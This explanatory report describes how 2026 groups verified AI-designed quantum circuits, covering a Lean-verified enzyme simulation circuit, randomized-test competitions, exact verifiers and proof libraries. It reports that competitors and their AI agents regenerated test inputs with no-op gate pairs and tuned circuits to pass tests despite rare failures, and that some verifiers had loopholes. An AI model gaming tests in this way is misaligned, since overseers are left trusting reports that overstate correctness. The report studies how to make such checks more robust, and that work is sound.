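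The requirement also rules out a less obvious trick, in which a circuit measures only the total spin and then returns a stored energy for the lowest doublet, quartet or sextet. The model also has states with each of these spins far above the window. The circuit would give the same answers for them as for the low-energy states, so it would fail for the same reason.

This protection takes few extra gates. In the published estimate for the enzyme problem, covering the window instead of just the ground state adds 0.85% to the number of walk steps.

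A root-mean-square limit allows rare large errors. A circuit that was exact in 999 of 1,000 runs and wrong by 31 millihartrees in the other would pass. A user would want to repeat the measurement before relying on the result.

### The energy bound that Lean checks

The circuit uses spectral amplification, the method behind the published estimate in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (2025). If a walk step rotates the phase by φ, the energy is

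E = E_low + Λ(1 + cos φ),

where E_low = −134.89 hartrees is below every energy in the model and Λ = 97.39 hartrees sets the scale. A cosine is nearly flat around its minimum. For energies just above E_low, an error in the phase therefore causes only a small error in the energy, and the circuit needs fewer steps. The number of steps is approximately

πλ_eff/(2ε), with λ_eff = √(G(2Λ − G)),

where G is the distance from E_low to the top of the window. If the window reached the middle of the energy range, the circuit would need about 153,000 steps. In fact G is at most 4.835 hartrees, so λ_eff is 30.3 hartrees and about 47,600 steps are enough.

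Proving this requires an upper limit on E₀, because the window starts there. Any state's average energy is at least E₀, so any trial state provides a limit. The best circuit's proof uses a quartet state that combines 3,000 arrangements of the electrons, and Lean checks that its energy is −130.1526 hartrees. The circuit never prepares this state. Without such a proof, the true window might reach higher than expected, and the circuit might take too few steps.

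The baseline uses a simpler state whose energy is 0.31 hartrees higher, so it needs about 3% more steps. A slightly tighter error formula cuts the new circuit's steps by another 0.2%, to 47,487.

### One qubit for each pair of orbital vectors

The main saving comes from how each walk step finds its rotation angles. Each term of the Hamiltonian acts on a combination of the 58 orbitals, described by a vector of 58 numbers. To apply a term, the circuit uses 57 rotations to turn this combination into a single orbital, acts on that orbital, and then reverses the rotations. A walk step does this twice. Each vector has its own 57 angles, each 13 bits long.

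The baseline stores the index of the chosen vector in binary and uses it to look up the angles in a table. It loads 19 angles at a time, which take up 19 × 13 = 247 of its 481 qubits.

The agents' circuit uses a one-hot register, in which exactly one qubit is 1 and its position identifies the chosen vector. Suppose there are four vectors, with qubits h₁ to h₄, and an angle bit is 1 only for vectors 1 and 3. That bit is then h₁ ⊕ h₃. Controlled-NOT gates can compute it, so reading the bit takes no T gates once the register is ready.

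The register has to cover 290 vectors. The circuit assigns two vectors to each qubit, so it uses 145 qubits instead of 290, plus an extra qubit s that records which vector in the pair to use. Let M₀ and M₁ be the angle bits for the first and second vectors of the chosen pair. The circuit has to select M₀ when s is 0 and M₁ when s is 1, which requires an AND.

The baseline already uses one AND for each angle bit, to switch the rotation on or off with a control qubit q. The new circuit makes both decisions with a single AND:

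(α ⊕ M₁)(β ⊕ M₀) ⊕ M₀₁, where β = qs and α = q ⊕ β.

M₀₁ is 1 when both vectors in the chosen pair have the bit set. If q is 0, the formula gives 0. If q is 1, it gives M₀ when s is 0 and M₁ when s is 1. Computing β takes one more AND per rotation, not per bit, so pairing the vectors halves the register with few extra T gates.

One-hot registers are not new. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (2025) found them slightly worse than table lookups because they needed more qubits, and suggested mixing one-hot and binary storage. The agents' circuit does this when it selects a term, storing one part of the term's number in 126 one-hot qubits and the other in 5 binary qubits, which cuts each lookup from 1,968 T gates to 390.

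| T gates per walk step | Baseline | New circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and their angles | 37,688 | 23,636 |
| Decoding the term's number | 264 | 440 |
| Spin swaps | 928 | 464 |
| Selecting the term, outer stage | 1,032 | 598 |
| Selecting the term, inner stage | 5,888 | 2,264 |
| Total | 45,800 | 27,402 |

The table leaves out reflections and the control of phase estimation, which add 268 T gates per step to the baseline.

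The baseline rotates only the spin-up qubits and swaps the spin-down qubits into their place when necessary, so that both spins can use the same rotations. Swapping two qubits flips the sign of one of their four basic joint states, (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2, and leaves the other three unchanged. The new circuit therefore checks whether an odd number of the 58 pairs are in that state and, if so, flips the overall sign. It uses one check for two rounds of swaps.

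For most of the run, the new circuit also uses 11 unprepared qubits from the phase register as extra work space, which it can do because it prepares the register gradually. The last 127 steps have no spare qubits, and each takes 37,642 T gates.

### Why the baseline is half the published cost

| | Published estimate | Baseline | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,150 | 481 | 333 |
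| Walk steps | 51,510 | about 49,060 | 47,487 |
| T gates per step | 38,140 | 46,068 | about 27,600 |
| Q·T | 2.26 × 10¹² | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

The published design holds all 57 angles at once, at 15 bits each. Shirobokov and colleagues shortened the angles to 13 bits, which is enough because reversing the sign of a vector does not change its term. They also applied compilation methods from *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (2026), including loading the angles in batches. This takes more T gates per step but less than half as many qubits. They also reduced the step count, because the published estimate used energies from two slightly different Hamiltonians, which made G too large.

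The new circuit uses 1.44 times fewer qubits than this baseline, 1.67 times fewer T gates per step and 3% fewer steps, which together give the 2.49× reduction. The baseline could also use the better energy bound, since that comes from a classical calculation and not from the circuit's design, and the reduction would then be about 2.4×. However, the baseline leaves out some approximation work that the verified circuit has to include, so a complete baseline would use slightly more T gates.

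### An accurate answer about an approximate model

The theorem bounds the circuit's error relative to the Hamiltonian in the specification. That Hamiltonian is a compressed version of the full 58-orbital one, with the interactions between electrons rewritten as a sum of 126 squares. The researchers fixed the compression so that agents could improve only the circuit, which also ruled out gains from a better compression.

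Coupled cluster, a classical approximation, provides evidence that the compression is accurate. The correlation energy it gives, the part of the energy due to electrons avoiding one another, differs by 0.28 millihartrees between the two Hamiltonians. Lean did not check this numerical comparison.

Classical computers have already calculated the energies of the 58-orbital model. *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method* (Menczer, van Damme and colleagues, 2024) reports a calculation on a single GPU server using DMRG, which stores a quantum state compactly as a chain of small tables. The doublet and quartet energies were within about 0.1 millihartrees of each other, and the sextet was roughly 75 millihartrees higher.

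This did not settle the order of the doublet and quartet in the real enzyme. The orbitals left out of the model have many small effects on the energies that add up to more than the 0.1-millihartree gap. Menczer and colleagues conclude that researchers need larger models that include these effects.

The verified circuit could not settle the order either. Its permitted error is ten times the gap, and the compression error alone exceeds the gap, although some of that error might cancel between the two states. Reducing the permitted error to 0.05 millihartrees would take about 20 times as many steps and still leave out the missing orbitals. Shirobokov and colleagues chose the model because it is a standard benchmark, and they expect the same circuit improvements to work in larger models, but each of those models would need its own proof.

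The classical results also need checking. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) reports that published DMRG energies for the sextet were 31.8 and 22.1 millihartrees too high in two smaller models of Compound I. Those calculations had met their stopping criteria but settled on the wrong state. For the 58-orbital sextet, Koh and colleagues used a different classical method, which did not fully converge.

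### Preparing the trial state

The theorem assumes that the circuit starts in an eigenstate, but in practice a chemist can prepare only an approximate trial state. Phase estimation then behaves as if it had picked an eigenstate at random, with probability equal to its squared overlap with the trial state. If the squared overlap with the ground state is 0.5, finding the ground-state energy takes two runs on average, and each run needs a freshly prepared trial state.

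The choice of trial state can determine whether the calculation works. Koh and colleagues built trial states from both the correct and the incorrect DMRG solutions, and the squared overlaps of these states with the reference state differed by more than ten orders of magnitude. Even a perfect circuit would almost never find the ground state if it started from the trial state built from the incorrect solution.

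Neither the certified figure nor the baseline includes this preparation. *Quantum Loading of Charge and Spin-Adapted MPS* (Hennefarth, Gover and colleagues, 2026) presents circuits that load DMRG states for the same 58-orbital model. Each uses about 10⁸ Toffoli gates, or 4 × 10⁸ T gates, which is 30% of the enzyme circuit's total. They need about 303 qubits, so they would fit within the enzyme circuit's 333. Adding this preparation to both circuits would lower the 2.49× reduction to about 2.25×.

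These loading circuits save gates by using symmetries in electron spin and number. Hennefarth and colleagues estimate that loading would take 1.45 to 3.10 billion Toffolis without these symmetries. That would be four to nine times as many T gates as the whole enzyme circuit uses. A different method, from *Faster matrix product state preparation by exploiting symmetry-induced block-sparsity* (2026), uses about half as many gates as theirs but twice as many qubits. None of these estimates measures how close the loaded state is to the true ground state.

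### The three simulations and future hardware

Shirobokov and colleagues use two broadly defined stages of future hardware for comparison. The nearer stage has 500 to 2,000 logical qubits and can perform 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ T gates. The later stage has 5,000 to 20,000 logical qubits and can perform 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ T gates.

| Simulation | Baseline: qubits, T gates | New circuit: qubits, T gates | Range needed for the new circuit |
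|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | 481, 2.26 × 10⁹ | 333, 1.31 × 10⁹ | nearer |
| Fusion, average run | 5,650, 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 4,338, 1.06 × 10¹¹ | later |
| Photochemistry | 6,198, 8.04 × 10¹¹ | 6,033, 1.00 × 10¹¹ | later |

The baseline enzyme circuit was already within the range of the nearer-term machines, so the agents' improvement lets a somewhat smaller machine in that range run the calculation. For fusion and photochemistry, the baselines needed more T gates than even the later machines could perform. The new circuits are within the later machines' limits, including those for the longest fusion runs, which need 1.9 × 10¹¹ T gates.

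Koh and colleagues estimate from earlier circuits that a phase-estimation run for the enzyme's sextet would need 4.7 to 14.8 million physical qubits on an ion-trap machine and take 0.87 days. The new circuit has about a third fewer T gates than the published design, so a run could be correspondingly shorter.

They also estimate a break-even price, the hourly rate for the whole machine at which the quantum and classical calculations cost the same. Among six of their seven systems, including the enzyme, the highest break-even price is $1,388, for a ruthenium catalyst. The enzyme's is lower, and would stay below about $2,100 even if the new circuit shortened the run by a third. Their reference price is $7,000, the current hourly rate for a machine with only 36 qubits. The classical costs are partly extrapolated, but the comparison suggests that a machine able to run the enzyme circuit would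 not necessarily be the cheaper way to study this model.

In June, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* that the two companies plan to have error-corrected machines within two years. The first such machines may still be far too small to run the enzyme circuit, which has 1.3 billion T gates.

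## How other groups checked AI-designed circuits in 2026

Several other groups used AI agents to design quantum circuits in 2026, and most checked the results with tests. Tests give the agents an answer within seconds or minutes, but they usually limit the agents to circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate. They can also miss errors on rare inputs, which matter more for some uses of a circuit than for others.

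### A secret circuit and a public test

Several of these groups share a testing method that comes from research on breaking cryptography. Bitcoin and Ethereum protect accounts with private keys. On a large enough quantum computer, Shor's algorithm could calculate a private key from the matching public key, and most of the computation would be adding points on the elliptic curve secp256k1. In March 2026, Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimated how many qubits and gates such an attack would need.

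*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's circuit among those that specialists designed by hand and with heuristic search. The circuit is important for AI-designed circuits mainly because later projects adopted the test that came with it.

The researchers kept the circuit secret because publishing it could have helped attackers. Khattar and colleagues explain that they instead released the simulator, the test program and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof shows that the hidden circuit passed its randomized tests. It gives an outsider the same evidence as watching the tests, but does not cover inputs that the tests did not try.

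The test program chooses its inputs using a hash of the circuit file, a number that looks random and changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. The designer can't know the inputs until the circuit is fixed, so they can't store the right answers in advance.

### Circuits tuned to pass

In late May, the company Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail, a public competition to find a better circuit for adding points on the same curve. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates in a run. By 26 July, more than 100 participants and their AI agents had lowered the score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, half of Google's figure. Khattar and colleagues report that most participants had no background in quantum computing.

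The test program ran each submission on 9,024 inputs. For each input, it checked that the output was correct, that the ancillas had returned to zero, and that no unwanted phase remained. It rejected the circuit if any check failed.

Even so, the competition allowed circuits that fail on rare inputs, because tolerating a few failures saves gates. Adding two points requires a division, and the usual method takes more steps for some numbers than for others. A circuit that handles every number must include enough steps for the number that needs the most. Leaving out the last few steps saves gates in every run and gives a wrong answer only for the numbers that need them. Google's circuit makes a similar trade-off, failing on at most about 0.01% of inputs.

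If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests is (1 − ε)⁹⁰²⁴.

| Inputs on which the circuit fails | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 41% |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.19% | about 1 in 28 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 2 × 10³⁹ |

A participant whose circuit failed could try again with different test inputs. Applying an X gate twice to the same qubit does nothing, but moving such a pair to another qubit changes the file's hash and therefore the test inputs. The competition's circuits encode a 48-bit number in pairs of this kind, which gives about 280 trillion possible test sets. Participants could search for one that their circuit passed.

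Even a participant who tried all the test sets would probably not find one that a circuit could pass if it failed on much more than 0.37% of inputs. Passing is therefore good evidence that a circuit rarely fails, but weak evidence that it never does.

Long and colleagues measured the failures separately on fresh inputs. A version of the best July circuit, adapted for use in the full attack, gave the right result for 99.809% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack needs 28 point additions, so if failures are independent, about 95% of runs would have no failures. An attacker could check a recovered private key on an ordinary computer by calculating the matching public key, and run the attack again if the key was wrong.

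The adaptation was necessary because the competition fixed one of the two points in advance, while the most efficient form of the attack selects it from a table in superposition. Supporting this selection took 11 more qubits and about 30% more Toffoli gates. Tests on the competition's task could not have revealed this increase.

### From random tests to every input

Khattar and colleagues designed a later competition that prevents participants from searching for an easy test set. Its test program combines the circuit's hash with a secret number, so participants can't predict which inputs a modified file will receive. The competition is on the website Kaggle and has three tasks and a prize pool of $150,000.

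One task is to compute 1/√x, which a simulation uses to find the electric force between two particles. There are only 3,133,452 possible inputs, so the program tests them all. If a circuit fails to correct a sign after a measurement, the mistake shows up in only half the affected runs. The program therefore runs each input 64 times, which reduces the chance of missing the mistake on a given input to 1 in 2⁶⁴. Only an error that depends on a rare combination of measurement results could plausibly go undetected.

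Another task is to decode an error-correcting code as part of an algorithm for optimization problems. The circuit for this task has far too many possible inputs to test them all. The reference version has 86 million gates, and running it on 102,400 random inputs takes 150 seconds on one processor core.

The remaining task comes from quantum chemistry and involves lookup tables and rotations. The full chemistry algorithm also includes parts that the simulator cannot run, such as preparing arbitrary states. Formulas give the resources those parts need, so the score covers the whole algorithm even though the simulator tests only some of it.

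Khattar and colleagues report that their own AI agents improved significantly on the published designs for these tasks. So far they have released only hashes of their best circuits, which will let others confirm later that the circuits existed before the competition began.

Gu and colleagues, at Harvard and Anthropic, used a similar approach for eight tasks in numerical computing, chemistry, optimization, physics simulation and number theory. *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the process. Claude Mythos 5 wrote Python programs that generated circuits. A separate program tested the circuits on sampled inputs and returned a score and any errors, and Claude then revised its design. Some tasks allowed a small number of failures. The search for a point-addition circuit took about 53 hours. People provided the initial instructions and occasionally asked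 for a wider search.

In seven of the tasks, the new circuits need fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best earlier ones. The remaining task is finding modular inverses, the equivalent of reciprocals in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number. For example, 5 is the inverse of 3 modulo 7, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

An algorithm for finding inverses makes many decisions, and a reversible circuit normally has to record each one so that it can undo the calculation. Claude's circuit works out some of the earlier decisions from the numbers that remain when this takes few gates, and it records the others. This made a known classical algorithm called divsteps practical for reversible circuits.

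### Exact checks without simulation

Some properties of a large circuit can be checked completely without running it. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) chose three problems whose solutions can be checked this way. Agents built on Claude competed to find the best solutions, and a fixed program, the verifier, checked each solution exactly.

| Problem | What the verifier checks | Largest size | Best result at that size |
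|---|---|---|---|
| Representing electrons with qubits | all 101,025 pairs of operators follow the rule for electrons | 225 qubits | total operator size 37% below the standard method |
| Moving qubits next to each other on a chip | every required interaction happens exactly once, between neighbors | 64 qubits | 73% fewer swaps |
| Building circuits from controlled-NOTs and phase rotations | the output and phase for all 256 basis inputs | 8 qubits | 50% to 66% fewer controlled-NOTs |

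In the first problem, the researchers describe electrons with 450 operators, each a product of simple one-qubit gates. The representation is valid if swapping the order of any two operators reverses the sign of their product. An ordinary computer can check this for every pair without storing a quantum state. An operator's size is the number of qubits it acts on, and smaller operators usually lead to shorter circuits. The total size of the agents' operators was 23% below the best published result from a specialized optimizer.

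These cases complicate a distinction made by Shirobokov and colleagues, who cite this work as an example of AI circuit design limited to what a classical computer can simulate. The chip-layout verifier checks only the layout, so it accepts any kind of interaction between two qubits, including kinds that would make a 64-qubit circuit impossible to simulate in practice. It does not establish how accurately the finished circuit simulates a physical system.

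Clifford circuits, which ordinary computers can simulate, also allow thorough checking. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026), a language model writes programs that generate such circuits, and a verifier checks whether the circuits work and how well they tolerate faults.

Crichigno and Flammia had an AI agent write their verifiers. Because a verifier can contain mistakes, they tested each one before the competition with a problem whose answer they knew, deliberately broken solutions and, where possible, published results. One draft checked a circuit's phases but not its output bits, so it would have accepted a circuit that skipped its uncomputation and used half the resources a correct one needs. Testing with a deliberately broken circuit exposed the bug.

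The attempt to reproduce published results exposed missing terms in another verifier's Hamiltonian. It also showed that 237, the published best value for the standard method on a nine-site grid, was too high. A search through all 362,880 orderings confirmed that the best value was 201.

The agents' improvements are partly due to weak baselines. Before the competition, the researchers found that a simple rule beat the standard design for the chip-layout problem on every case they tried. They recorded this so that nobody would give the agents too much credit for the 73%.

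### Proofs for known algorithms and new designs

*QEDIA* describes a Lean library that uses quantum Hoare logic to prove results about eleven programs researchers already knew, including the quantum Fourier transform, phase estimation and several parts of a simulation of interacting electrons. AI agents wrote the library and the proofs under human supervision.

One of its theorems concerns a program that simulates a row of interacting quantum magnets. The Hamiltonian has two parts, A and B, and the program alternates short periods of evolution under each. If it simulates a time θ in N steps, the final state has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε with the correct state whenever

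ε ≥ θ²‖AB − BA‖/(2N).

Fidelity measures how close two states are and equals 1 if they are the same. Doubling the number of steps halves the guaranteed error. The theorem covers every starting state, simulation time and choice of interaction strengths, while a test would cover one combination at a time. The design and its error formula were already known, so the agents' task was to write a proof, not to find a better circuit.

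*Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm* (Suresh, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) describes ForShor, a system that uses Lean to support a search for new circuit designs. Order finding is the quantum part of Shor's method for factoring large numbers, and most of its gates perform multiplication. ForShor lets people and AI agents propose different ways of multiplying while reusing the proofs for the rest of the algorithm.

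The proposals all split large numbers into pieces. If each of two numbers is split into k pieces, ordinary multiplication takes k² smaller multiplications. Another method combines the pieces first and needs only 2k − 1, which is three instead of four for two pieces and five instead of nine for three. The circuit can split the smaller numbers again in the same way.

More pieces save multiplications but require more additions. They can also make the intermediate numbers wider, which adds gates at every later stage. A participant chooses how many pieces to use at each size and the order of the additions and shifts. For each choice, Lean requires proofs that:

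- the method uses exactly 2k − 1 combinations;
- the combinations are all different;
- each combination has the right value when the circuit uses it, and no shift discards information;
- the circuit returns every register to its original value.

The rules for choosing a method by size must also be in the right order. Once Lean accepts these facts, the existing theorems prove that the complete order-finding circuit is correct and give an upper bound on how quickly its gate count grows. The participant doesn't need to prove anything new about the rest of Shor's algorithm.

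Suresh and colleagues have opened this search to the public because trying every design is impractical. For 2,048-bit numbers and up to eight pieces, they estimate that proving the best known design optimal would take 3.2 × 10⁵¹ processor hours. When only two pieces are allowed, their program finds the best design in 5.6 seconds.

The short list of requirements gives participants less freedom. They cannot submit a completely different way of multiplying, even if it would use fewer gates. The DeepMind specifications accept any circuit that the library can express, but a team with a new design may have to write most of its proof from scratch.

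### When a test is enough

Random testing suits the attack on elliptic-curve keys because a user can recognize a wrong answer and run the circuit again. The same is true of the optimization algorithm in Khattar and colleagues' competition. It looks for a polynomial that meets as many conditions as possible, and an ordinary computer can count how many a proposed answer meets. In such cases, requiring a proof that the circuit works on every input would rule out errors that users can tolerate, and could force designers to add gates.

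The DeepMind simulations don't have this safeguard. If the fusion circuit gave a slightly wrong stopping power, researchers would have no reliable classical result to compare it with. Running the circuit again would reduce random variation but repeat any error in the design.

Random tests also need inputs drawn with the same probabilities as in the full algorithm. For the elliptic-curve attack, random points are a reasonable choice. In a physical simulation, those probabilities depend on where the particles go, which the simulation is meant to compute. Testing every input avoids this problem but is practical only for small subroutines.

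For very rare errors, testing every input can take less work than random testing. A tester needs about 88.7/ε random tests without a failure to establish with near certainty that a circuit fails on less than a fraction ε of inputs. The special case |y| = 1 in the arcsine circuit affects two of 16,777,217 inputs. Ruling out an error that rare would take about 740 million random tests, 44 times the number of inputs.

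The test of the 1/√x circuit establishes that each result is accurate, but not how the errors add up in a complete program. In the kind of simulation the circuit is intended for, 218 electrons form 23,653 pairs, and the program repeats the calculation for every pair in every time step. The DeepMind fusion theorem, by contrast, limits the error of the entire evolution.

Tests are better suited to the early part of a search because an agent can try an unfinished idea, see which inputs fail and fix the problem without writing a proof. Shirobokov and colleagues recommend testing first and proving afterwards when a classical computer can check the candidates, as they did for the arcsine. They consider proof essential for general algorithms with hundreds or thousands of qubits and for claims about inputs of every large size. The chip-layout problem shows that exact checks can sometimes reach such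 sizes too, if the property is simple enough.

Both approaches still require defining the problem. Anthropic reports that the researchers gave Claude its eight tasks in plain language, but the exact requirements were in the program that tested the circuits. That program plays the same role as a Lean specification, and a mistake in either can reward a useless design. For example, Crichigno and Flammia's draft verifier ignored output bits, and one DeepMind specification miscounted Toffoli gates.

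Submitting deliberately broken solutions, as Crichigno and Flammia do, could also expose mistakes in Lean specifications. Before the agents begin their search, a researcher could write a circuit that exploits a suspected loophole and see whether Lean accepts a proof that it meets the specification. A mathematical argument of this kind already shows that a circuit that ignores its input cannot pass the enzyme specification.
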